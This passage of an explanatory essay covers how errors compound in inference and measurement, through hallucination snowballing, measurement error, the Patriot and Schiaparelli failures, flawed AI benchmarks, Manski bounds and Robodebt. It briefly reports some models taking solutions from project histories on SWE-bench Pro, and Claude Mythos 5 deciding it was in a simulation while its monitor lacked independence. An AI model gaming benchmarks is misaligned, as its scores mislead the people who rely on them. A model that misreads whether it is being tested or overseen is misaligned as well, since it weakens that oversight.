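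The discarded history was one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

### Language models and their own earlier mistakes

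A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and each piece depends on the text before it. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. Once it has written "yes", the text doesn't show that "no" had a probability of 40%. If the model then justifies the "yes", it is doing best-guess inference.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a number is prime. The models usually answered yes or no before explaining. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 as a factor, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor. In such separate checks, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Many of the false claims therefore came from justifying an earlier answer, since the models could identify them as false.

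That experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because newer models often work through a problem before they answer. But a long task still has many steps, and a model can make the same mistake between them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and told them at every turn which numbers to add to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy at each turn fell as the task went on.

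A model might do worse on a long text even if the text contains no mistakes, so the researchers separated the effect of length from the effect of errors. They replaced the record of the model's earlier turns with records of the same length that contained different proportions of wrong answers. The model was less accurate on its next turn when the record contained more wrong answers, an effect the researchers called self-conditioning. It also affected larger models, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

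The Claude incidents of 2026 show that reasoning does not remove the problem in more open-ended work. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned at length, but after concluding that it was in a simulation, it interpreted what it saw next in light of that conclusion. As with GPT-4 and the number 13, separate copies of the model that did not have the history of its earlier conclusions judged the same evidence better.

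### When errors build up and when correction works

Small chances of error add up over many steps, even when no error causes another. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a system can complete with the same chance of success.

If the first error in a 100-step task raises the chance of error at every later step from 1% to 10%, the chance of a perfect run is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after an error. But the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 4.3. Recording accuracy at each step can reveal this difference, which a test that records only whether the whole task succeeded would miss.

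Errors can also have a common cause. If an agent misreads its instructions at the start of a run, it may get every step wrong in the same way, while in another run it reads them correctly and makes no errors. Multiplying the average accuracy of the steps would then greatly underestimate the chance of a perfect run.

Self-correction stops errors from building up if the system finds them often enough. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake into correct work, and a 10% chance that the system notices and repairs an existing one. Over a long task, the work will contain a mistake about 9% of the time. Without repairs, it would contain one 63% of the time after 100 steps, and almost always after 500.

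A check works best when it does not depend on the conclusion it is checking. Running a program tests it better than rereading the argument that it should work, and a fresh copy of a model may flag a problem that the original explained away. The monitor in the Mythos 5 case lacked this independence until researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript.

Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 steps are wrong, and a checker repairs 8 of them but spoils 5% of the correct ones. The number of errors rises from 10 to about 52. The more accurate a system already is, the lower its checker's false-alarm rate must be for checking to reduce errors.

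A system that corrects a mistake must also correct the conclusions it drew from that mistake, but it should keep whatever did not depend on it. If it corrects the address on a parcel, for example, it must also recalculate the delivery date. In Tempe, the software could revise a wrong label, but each time it did, it also discarded positions that were still useful.

### Counting the same evidence twice

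A chain of inference can also go wrong by counting one piece of evidence twice. Suppose you think a road is as likely to be closed as open, and then two sources that are each right 80% of the time both say it is closed. If their errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds of a closure by 4, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability is about 94%. If one source copied the other, the second report adds nothing and the probability is still 80%.

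Counting copies as independent reports can quickly produce near-certainty. Five independent reports of this quality would justify a probability of 99.9%, but five copies of one report still justify only 80%. Often nobody knows whether a source is independent. If there is an even chance that the second source copied the first, the two reports together justify a probability of about 86%. This is slightly below the midpoint between 80% (if copied) and 94% (if independent), because agreement is some evidence of copying.

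An AI agent can easily mistake a copy of its own evidence for new evidence. It might read a doubtful claim on a web page, save it in a summary without its source, and later take the summary as confirmation. Several agents that read the same page can also appear to have reached the same conclusion independently. Recording where each claim came from helps to reveal such copies, but not every link between sources.

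A system can even use its own prediction as new evidence. Suppose the courier's program calculates a probability of 0.58 that the parcel will arrive by Friday, treats this as certain because it is more likely than not, and then uses it to recheck the address. Arrival by Friday is nine times as likely for town A as for town B, so the probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.93. If the program repeats the check, the probability rises to 0.99, although the parcel has not arrived and nobody has looked at the label again.

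## Measured values that are wrong

A chain of inference can also start from a wrong measurement. Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true value. Every instrument produces some error, and the harm depends on how the errors combine as readings accumulate.

### Random, systematic and planted error

Random error varies unpredictably from one reading to the next. A patient's blood pressure might read 128, then 121, then 125 within a few minutes. Systematic error pushes every reading in the same direction, as when a cuff that is too small for the arm makes them all too high. Planted error is error that someone introduces on purpose, for example by winding back a car's odometer before selling it.

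Averaging reduces only random error. Suppose the small cuff adds 10 points to every reading, and random error typically adds or subtracts another 6. If the random errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical random error in the average of n readings is 6/√n, which is 3 points after 4 readings and 1 point after 36. The average still includes the 10 points from the cuff, just as the bathroom scale stayed about 3 kg too high.

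Comparing the instrument with a trusted reference and subtracting the difference can correct systematic error. This may not work if someone planted the error, because they can make it look plausible, change it after somebody notices, or interfere with the reference too.

False satellite-navigation signals are a large-scale example of planted error. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and other flight staff, reported in September 2024 that such signals were affecting about 1,500 flights a day, up from about 300 in January. Crews saw their displayed position move far from the true one, and some got urgent warnings to climb when no ground was near. On some aircraft the faults continued after the flight had left the area, because other systems had taken in the false position. Averaging many position fixes doesn't help, because fixes from the same false signal agree with one another.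 To check its position, a crew needs a source that the signal can't affect, such as a ground controller's radar.

### How noise shrinks an effect

Statisticians usually describe random error with the classical error model:

recorded value = true value + independent noise

When a program uses noisy values to learn how one quantity depends on another, the noise does harm however large the data set, even if it averages zero and is unrelated to the true value.

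Suppose a program learns how soil moisture affects crop yield, and each extra unit of moisture really adds 2 units of yield. The true moisture varies between fields with a variance of 4 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The sensors add noise with a variance of 1. The program fits a straight line to the readings and yields, and the slope of the best-fitting line is:

slope = covariance of input and outcome ÷ variance of input

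Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. With perfect sensors, the covariance between the readings and the yield would be 2 × 4 = 8, and the slope would be 8/4, or 2. Sensor noise is unrelated to the yield, so the covariance stays at 8. But the noise raises the variance of the readings to 4 + 1 = 5, so the slope falls to 8/5, or 1.6.

This happens because the highest readings are partly due to the sensor reading too high. If moisture and noise both follow bell curves, a field whose reading is 5 units above average is only about 4 units wetter than average, so it yields 8 units more. In the program's data, 8 extra units of yield go with 5 extra units of measured moisture, or 1.6 per unit. More data would not help, because a million fields would only make the estimate of 1.6 more precise.

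Noise in the recorded yields would make the slope less certain without pulling it in either direction. Errors in the moisture values don't shrink the slope either if they are independent of the recorded value instead of the true one. For example, if an irrigation system is set to a moisture level in each field, and the true moisture scatters around that recorded level, the slope stays at 2.

The reliability of the readings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, here 0.8. Dividing the estimated slope of 1.6 by the reliability gives the true slope of 2. This correction requires knowing how noisy the sensors are, for example from taking two readings in each field and seeing how far they differ.

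The slope of 1.6 is the best one for predicting another field's yield from the same kind of sensor, because the new reading will contain the same sort of noise. It is the wrong slope for deciding whether to irrigate, because adding a unit of moisture actually raises yield by 2 units. A program using 1.6 would underestimate the benefit of watering by a fifth. Its predictions would also be wrong if the farmer bought better sensors and kept the old slope.

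### How noise creates an effect

Noise can also make a program find an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose doctors give larger doses of a drug to sicker patients, and the drug doesn't affect how long patients stay in hospital. An analyst who compares doses with lengths of stay will find that patients on larger doses stay longer. The usual remedy is to control for severity by comparing equally ill patients. This works if the records show severity exactly.

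Let Z be the true severity, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The length of stay, Y, equals Z on a suitable scale. The dose, X, is Z plus noise with a variance of 1, and the hospital's recorded severity is Z plus separate noise with a variance of 0.25. With no controls, the slope of Y on X is 1/2. Controlling for the true severity gives the correct coefficient on X, which is 0, but controlling for the recorded severity gives 1/6.

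The 1/6 comes from how a regression combines clues. Since Y equals Z, the regression is in effect estimating each patient's true severity from the dose and the record. The best estimate weights each clue by 1 divided by its noise variance, which gives 1 for the dose and 4 for the record. What the analyst knows about patients in general also counts, with a weight of 1, because severity varies among them with a variance of 1. The weights add up to 6, and the general average is 0, so:

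estimated stay = (1/6) × dose + (4/6) × recorded severity

Among patients with the same recorded severity, those on larger doses tend to be sicker than their records show, because their doctors noticed something that was not recorded. This difference appears in the regression as an effect of the drug, so an analyst who treats the recorded severity as exact will conclude that the drug lengthens hospital stays.

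The hospital's records in this example have a reliability of 1/1.25, or 0.8, which is not especially bad, and controlling for them removes two thirds of the false effect. But the remaining third looks more convincing with more data. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The drug's false effect would pass this test in about half of studies with 20 patients and about 99% of studies with 100.

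Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found the same pattern in simulations of psychological research. Psychologists often use a regression like this one to support the claim that a test predicts something beyond what related tests already predict. Under conditions common in psychology, false positives were extremely frequent, with rates approaching 100% in some cases. The rate was highest when samples were large and reliability was moderate. The control works when reliability is perfect. When all the measures have very low reliability, little of the false effect would be left to detect, which is probably why moderate reliability is the worst case.

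They suspect that a large proportion of such claims in the literature are spurious. They recommend methods that treat the true quantity as not directly observed and include measurement error in the model. An automated system that analyses data can do this too, but it needs information about how reliable each column is, which a spreadsheet of recorded values seldom contains.

### Significant results from noisy data

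Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman argued in *Measurement error and the replication crisis* (2017) that measurement error does not always reduce effect sizes. Noise usually shrinks a simple effect, so researchers sometimes reason that an effect that reached significance despite a poor instrument must be larger than it looks. Loken and Gelman rejected this reasoning.

An example shows what is wrong with the reasoning. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and a noisy questionnaire lowers it to 0.12. In a study of 50 people, a positive correlation has to be at least 0.28 to be significant, so any significant positive result is at least 1.8 times the true value. The noise makes such a result rarer but no more trustworthy. A researcher who adjusts 0.28 upwards to allow for the noise gets 0.35, which is even further from the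 true value.

Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) argues that the article's simulation confuses measurement error with sampling error, which is the luck of who ends up in a study, and that the usual shrinkage returns once the measurement error is the same throughout. Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023) recounts that Gelman himself published a doctoral student's doubts about the code. The two sides also use words differently. In an interview about the article, Gelman (2017) counted small samples, unexplained factors and poor instruments all as noise.

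The critics have a point about the cause. In the questionnaire example, the exaggeration comes from the small sample and from looking only at significant results. The questionnaire alone would have produced an underestimate. But this means the warning about significant results does not depend on the disputed simulation.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to a small error in the battery's timekeeping.

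The Patriot's radar first searched a wide area. When it detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed signals only from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds. One tenth has endless digits in binary, as one third does in decimal, and the computer could keep only 24 bits. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error grows to about a third of a second.

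| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The error was systematic, since every tenth of a second added to it in the same direction. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* also describes it as proportional to the time on the clock. A prediction depends on the time between two detections. The usual explanation for why the error mattered is that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the software, so the two times had different errors. If both times had shared the same error, it should have nearly cancelled when one was subtracted from the other.

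The Army had two weeks' warning, because on 11 February its Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. Israeli commanders used data recorders on their Patriots, but US commanders had decided against it because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Project Office officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grows steadily with time, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours.

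The Army did not use the data to calculate that limit. Its programmers corrected the software and released a new version on 16 February. On 21 February the project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not define "very long" because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The designers had expected a Patriot to operate for only a few hours at one location. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours by the time of the attack, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

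A limit on running time would have caught this error, which nobody could have spotted from the clock's value because a time that is a third of a second off looks like any other. Calculating the 20-hour figure takes one line of arithmetic, and restarting the system, which reset the clock to zero, took 60 to 90 seconds.

The software might also have treated an empty range gate as possible evidence of its own error. If a wide search finds something that resembles a Scud and the next look finds nothing, either the object was not a Scud or the radar is looking in the wrong place. Searching the wider area again would have helped distinguish the two. It would not have guaranteed an interception, but the battery never engaged the Scud.

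### The Schiaparelli Mars lander

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on 19 October 2016 because of an obvious error. The lander's radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis, so the software needed to know which way the lander was pointing to convert that distance into an altitude. The software tracked the lander's orientation by starting from a known orientation and adding up the rotation rates that gyroscopes measured.

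Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, a shortened version of the inquiry board's report, gives the sequence of events:

1. The parachute opened and the lander swung so sharply that its rotation exceeded the highest rate the gyroscopes could measure. The sensor unit raised a flag to show that it had reached this limit, a condition called saturation.
2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate. It was really swinging back and forth. Adding up the assumed rotation put the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, so that the lander appeared to be nearly upside down.
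3. The swinging died away, but the wrong orientation remained. When the radar came on, about a minute after the parachute opened, its distances were sound. The software multiplied them by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become an altitude of 3.9 km below the ground.
4. The software compared the radar with its other estimates and found that they disagreed for more than five seconds. It then used the radar anyway, since landing without it was impossible, and combined its distances with the wrong orientation.
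5. Because the computed altitude was below the limit for doing so, the software released the parachute. It fired the thrusters and switched them off after three seconds, when the lander was about 3.7 km up. The lander fell for another 34 seconds and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

The thrusters should have fired for about 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander also started the systems it was meant to use on the ground, as though it had already landed.

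A saturated reading is a lower limit on how fast the lander is turning, but the software used it as the exact rate. It didn't use the available warning, just as hardly any phone apps use the error radius.

The engineers believed that the flag would stay up for 15 milliseconds. Even at 200 degrees per second, that would have added an error of only 3 degrees, and the inquiry board thought the landing would then probably have succeeded. Nobody had recorded the flag's real duration when the unit was delivered or tested the unit's behaviour at saturation afterwards. Simulations before the flight had shown that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible. But the simulated parachute's area did not pulse as a real parachute's does at supersonic speeds, so the engineers expected much gentler motion and did not plan for saturation.

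Several simple checks would have caught the wrong altitude, and the board recommended them for later missions. An altitude above the ground cannot be negative, and it cannot go from 3.7 km to below zero in a second. The estimated orientation was also impossible, because the radar was receiving echoes from the surface of Mars and could not have done so while pointing at the sky.

The software detected that something was wrong, but its designers had assumed that any disagreement would be caused by the radar, so the software never checked the orientation. A check also needs a safe action to follow it, since a falling lander cannot report an error and stop. The board believed that the software could have used the radar to work out which way was down, and that a landing might still have been possible.

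Schiaparelli's checks would not have prevented the strike on the barracks at Dhahran, because the wrong value there was plausible. Catching such an error requires knowing how fast it grows or comparing the value with an independent one.

### AI benchmarks as faulty instruments

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an answer key or automatic tests. If the key is wrong, the benchmark score is wrong too, because a model loses points for correct answers.

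FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, original problems written by expert mathematicians and run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

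The set of problems had changed since 2024, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but the first reviewers probably missed many errors. A reviewer who overlooks a subtle mistake records the problem as sound, which can make the measured error rate too low.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. We would expect this if most of the faults had lowered every model's score. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. Such an error largely cancels out in a comparison of two models, but it still distorts an estimate of how much mathematics a model can do.

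Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* had made an inference of the second kind. Models had solved 57% of the problems, and the paper concluded that 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which seemed cautious when Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. If the error rate was really 42%, faulty problems could account for nearly everything the models had failed to solve. This is the extreme case, since some of the errors may have left a problem solvable, but the 10% allowance was clearly too small.

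Errors in coding benchmarks can raise or lower scores. SWE-bench Pro gives a model tasks from real software projects and runs tests on the code it writes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace an older benchmark that OpenAI had found to be flawed. In July, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

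An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed some broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outside audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Those figures exclude tasks that are broken because they are too easy to pass.

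Some of the tests rejected correct code because it differed from the original programmer's in ways the instructions didn't mention. Other instructions left out requirements that the tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. These faults lower the score, but some tests checked so little that incomplete work could pass, which raises it.

Models appear to have passed broken tasks. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3 must have come from broken tasks. Possible explanations are weak tests and copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the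 projects' own records of past changes.

Some errors raise SWE-bench Pro scores and others lower them, so nobody can correct an old score by adding a fixed number of points. OpenAI therefore responded to its audit by changing which benchmark it recommends, whereas Epoch's correction produced new scores. OpenAI also uses such results when deciding whether a model is safe to release, so a score that is too low could hide a dangerous ability, and one that is too high could lead safety researchers to work on the wrong problem.

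Better models make these faults easier to find. If several models reach the same answer to a problem and the answer key has a different one, the key is worth checking. However, models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Epoch and OpenAI both had people review what the AI systems flagged.

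## Values the evidence does not settle

A value is under-determined when several possibilities fit the available evidence equally well. This can happen even when every measurement is exact. For example, the total on a restaurant bill can be correct without showing how much each friend ate.

Suppose a meter records a household's total electricity use each day, and a program has to estimate how much of it the fridge uses. The total is about 10 kilowatt-hours, and each reading is typically off by 0.5. After 100 days, the typical error in the average falls to 0.05, but the readings still don't determine the fridge's share, because 2 for the fridge and 8 for everything else add up to the same total as 1 and 9. Another year of ordinary days would not help. A plug-in meter on the fridge would determine its share in a day, and a reading taken while the family was away would nearly do so.

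More data of the same kind improves a noisy estimate, but for an under-determined one it shrinks the reported margin of error without reducing the real uncertainty. This problem affects goals as well as physical quantities, since a person's choices can fit several different goals.

### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed methods for working out how much a set of data leaves open. His basic approach is to find and report the lowest and highest values that fit the data.

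For example, a council asks 1,000 residents whether they want a street closed to cars. Of these, 800 answer, and 480 (60% of those who answer) say yes. The council doesn't know what the other 200 think. If all 200 would say no, the share in favour is 480/1,000, or 48%. If all 200 would say yes, it is 680/1,000, or 68%. Unless the council makes an assumption about the people who did not answer, it can conclude only that the share is between 48% and 68%.

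The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the residents did not answer. It would be just as wide if the survey went to 100,000 residents and 20% of them did not answer.

The usual margin of error, by contrast, shrinks as the sample grows. If the 1,000 residents are a random sample from a large city, an analyst who ignores the missing answers would report 60%, plus or minus 3.4 points. With 100,000 residents, the margin falls to about 0.3 points. It shrinks whether or not 60% is right for the whole city, because it measures only the chance variation in who was sampled.

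The council can narrow the range by assuming something about the 200:

| Assumption about the 200 who did not answer | Share of all 1,000 in favour |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 68% |
| No more than 60% of them would say yes | 48% to 60% |
| Between 50% and 70% of them would say yes | 58% to 62% |
| Exactly 60% of them would say yes | 60% |

Every row uses the same data, so the answers become more exact only because the assumptions become stronger. Nothing in the 800 replies supports one row over another. People who didn't care about the street may not have bothered to reply, or those who drive along it may have been too busy.

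Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Anyone who believes the assumption in the last row must also believe the weaker ones above it, so that assumption can't be more credible than they are.

### Incredible certitude, and the demand for one number

Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact conclusions that depend on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws would do to the federal budget. In March 2010 it estimated that the health reform then before Congress would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. The figure depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to the reform.

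An exact estimate can also make a policy look like the best available. Manski, in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, notes that researchers use point estimates of policies' effects to identify the optimal policy. If the estimates are not credible, neither is the claim that the policy is optimal.

The usual objection to giving a range is that decision-makers need one number. President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist who offered him a range that ranges were for cattle. The objection has some merit, because a budget has to add up and an official who receives a wide range may pick whichever end suits them.

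The council must choose one action, but that doesn't require a single estimate. If its rule is to close the street when at least 40% of residents want it, the range of 48% to 68% is enough to decide. If the rule requires a majority, the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the council should follow up on the missing replies. If it used a single estimate of 60%, it would close the street under either rule and wouldn't see that only the decision under the majority rule depended on an assumption.

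Point estimates don't stop people choosing convenient figures either. Two analysts with different assumptions can each publish an exact number that contradicts the other's, a situation Manski calls "dueling certitudes". If a form has space for only one number, the writer can use the bounds to choose it. An estimate of 58%, the midpoint, can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points, while 60% can be wrong by 12.

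The bounds can be too cautious. It would be strange if all 200 residents who didn't reply had the same opinion, and an analyst who has run many such surveys may know that people who don't reply usually differ from the rest by only a few points. That knowledge is evidence for a narrower range. The analyst can also represent the remaining uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

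### Filling in missing data

Much software can't process a table with missing values, so analysts fill them in, which statisticians call imputation. The simplest method gives each missing entry a single value, such as the average of the recorded values or a model's best prediction. Later steps then treat the filled-in values as if they had been recorded.

In the council's survey, an analyst might mark 120 of the 200 missing answers as yes and 80 as no, which keeps the share at 60%. The software then calculates the margin of error from 1,000 answers, although only 800 people answered. The variance of the share, in squared percentage points, is 0.6 × 0.4 × 10,000 ÷ n, where n is the number of answers. It is 3.0 for 800 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. Filling in the missing answers therefore lowers the calculated variance by a fifth without adding any information.

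The American statistician Donald Rubin proposed multiple imputation in the 1970s to correct this. It fills in the blanks several times and uses the differences between the versions to measure how much the missing data matter. For the survey, it works like this:

1. Draw a plausible share of yes answers, using the 800 replies. It won't be exactly 60% each time, because 800 replies don't fix the city's share exactly. It might be 61% or 58%.
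2. Fill in each of the 200 blanks at random with that chance of a yes.
3. Calculate the overall share and its variance from the completed table.
4. Repeat the steps above until there are m completed tables, and average the m shares to get the final estimate.

Rubin's rule then combines the variances:

total variance = within + (1 + 1/m) × between

"Within" is the average variance inside each completed table, about 2.4. "Between" is the variance of the m shares around their average. The missing answers make up a fifth of the table, so the share among them counts for only a fifth of the result, and the between variance should be about 0.6. With a very large number of tables, the total is 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0, exactly the variance of a share estimated from 800 real answers. With five tables, it is 2.4 + 1.2 × 0.6, or 3.12. The extra 1/m accounts for the random error from averaging only five fillings.

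In such a simple survey, an analyst could get the same result by dropping the blanks. Multiple imputation is more useful when each record has many entries and the missing ones differ from record to record, because dropping every incomplete record would then discard a lot of real data.

Multiple imputation does not solve the problem that Manski's bounds describe. As used above, it draws the missing answers from the same pattern as the recorded ones, so it assumes that silent residents are like those who replied. It produces an estimate of about 60%, plus or minus 3.5 points, but that margin is valid only if the assumption is true. An analyst can test how much the estimate depends on this assumption by filling in the missing answers under other assumptions. For example, if only 40% of the silent residents would say yes, the overall share falls to 56%.

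### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated debts for people who had received welfare benefits. Where it lacked their fortnightly earnings, it worked them out from a yearly income figure and treated the results as facts.

Benefits in Australia depend on a person's income in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services had the fortnightly amounts people had reported, and it obtained yearly totals from the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided each yearly total evenly over the fortnights and compared that average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they didn't, it demanded the money back.

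For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim a benefit for the other half. They correctly report zero income for each of those 13 fortnights on benefit. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system therefore wrongly treats A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in all.

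The system calculated the debt as the amount by which this income would have reduced the benefit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, although the true debt is zero.

The yearly total and the division were correct, but A$26,000 a year fits a steady income just as well as six months of work. Under Manski's approach, the debt could range from nothing to A$6,500. The person owes nothing if they earned nothing while on benefit, but they owe the full amount if they secretly earned A$1,100 or more in each of those fortnights, because they were then not entitled to any of the benefit. The yearly figure is consistent with both, so on its own it is no evidence of whether they owe anything, or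 how much.

Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. People who claim benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have such steady earnings, because they often claim when their work has stopped. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data for the later public inquiry, warned about the error in 2017. He told the ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

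#### How the scheme replaced evidence with an assumption

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the inquiry's overview, reports that officers used to check about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details of each payment, the one kind of evidence that could settle the matter. Robodebt aimed to examine about 867,000 mismatches from three financial years, and most of the expected savings depended on removing officers from this process.

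The new system relied on recipients to supply the missing information, for periods up to about five years earlier. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 trials only about 40% of people made contact, and the system used the average for the rest because they had not responded.

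People who answered could also end up with an averaged debt. Some logged on and confirmed the employer's name and the yearly amount because both were right. Nobody warned them that the system would then spread that amount over the whole period. By late January 2017, 76% of the 99,404 people who had gone through the online version had debts that relied on averaging.

The information available to the system did not determine the debts, so no calculation from that information alone could have made them accurate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, missed this problem in an April 2017 report, which concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information.

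In September 2019, Australia's Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence for the department's assumption that the person had earned a consistent amount each fortnight, over exactly the period the employer had declared. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and a court declared that such income could not prove a debt.

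#### Findings, harm and compensation

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. By the time of the judgment, it had agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts.

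In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that some recipients went deeply into debt or went without food, and some died by suicide as a result.

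In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful, and policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission initially decided not to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being drafted, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because there was not enough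 evidence admissible in a criminal court.

The first class action settlement, in 2021, was for A$112 million. The claimants later appealed, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists a further A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme, and A$13.5 million in legal costs. The settlement's administrators expect to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027. They expect payments to people who chose an individual assessment to start in mid-2028. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AAP puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

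Better statistics alone would not have prevented this, since some of those involved concealed the problem. Concealment was easier because debt notices showed the amount owed without explaining how the system had calculated it, so the assumption was not visible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies document the basis for the assumptions in such schemes and that outside experts be able to examine the rules used in automated decisions.

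Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions in November 2026. The House of Representatives was considering a bill that a member of parliament had introduced in September. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. The centre pointed to a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimated their needs, and assessors were not allowed to correct it.

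### Models that fit the data equally well

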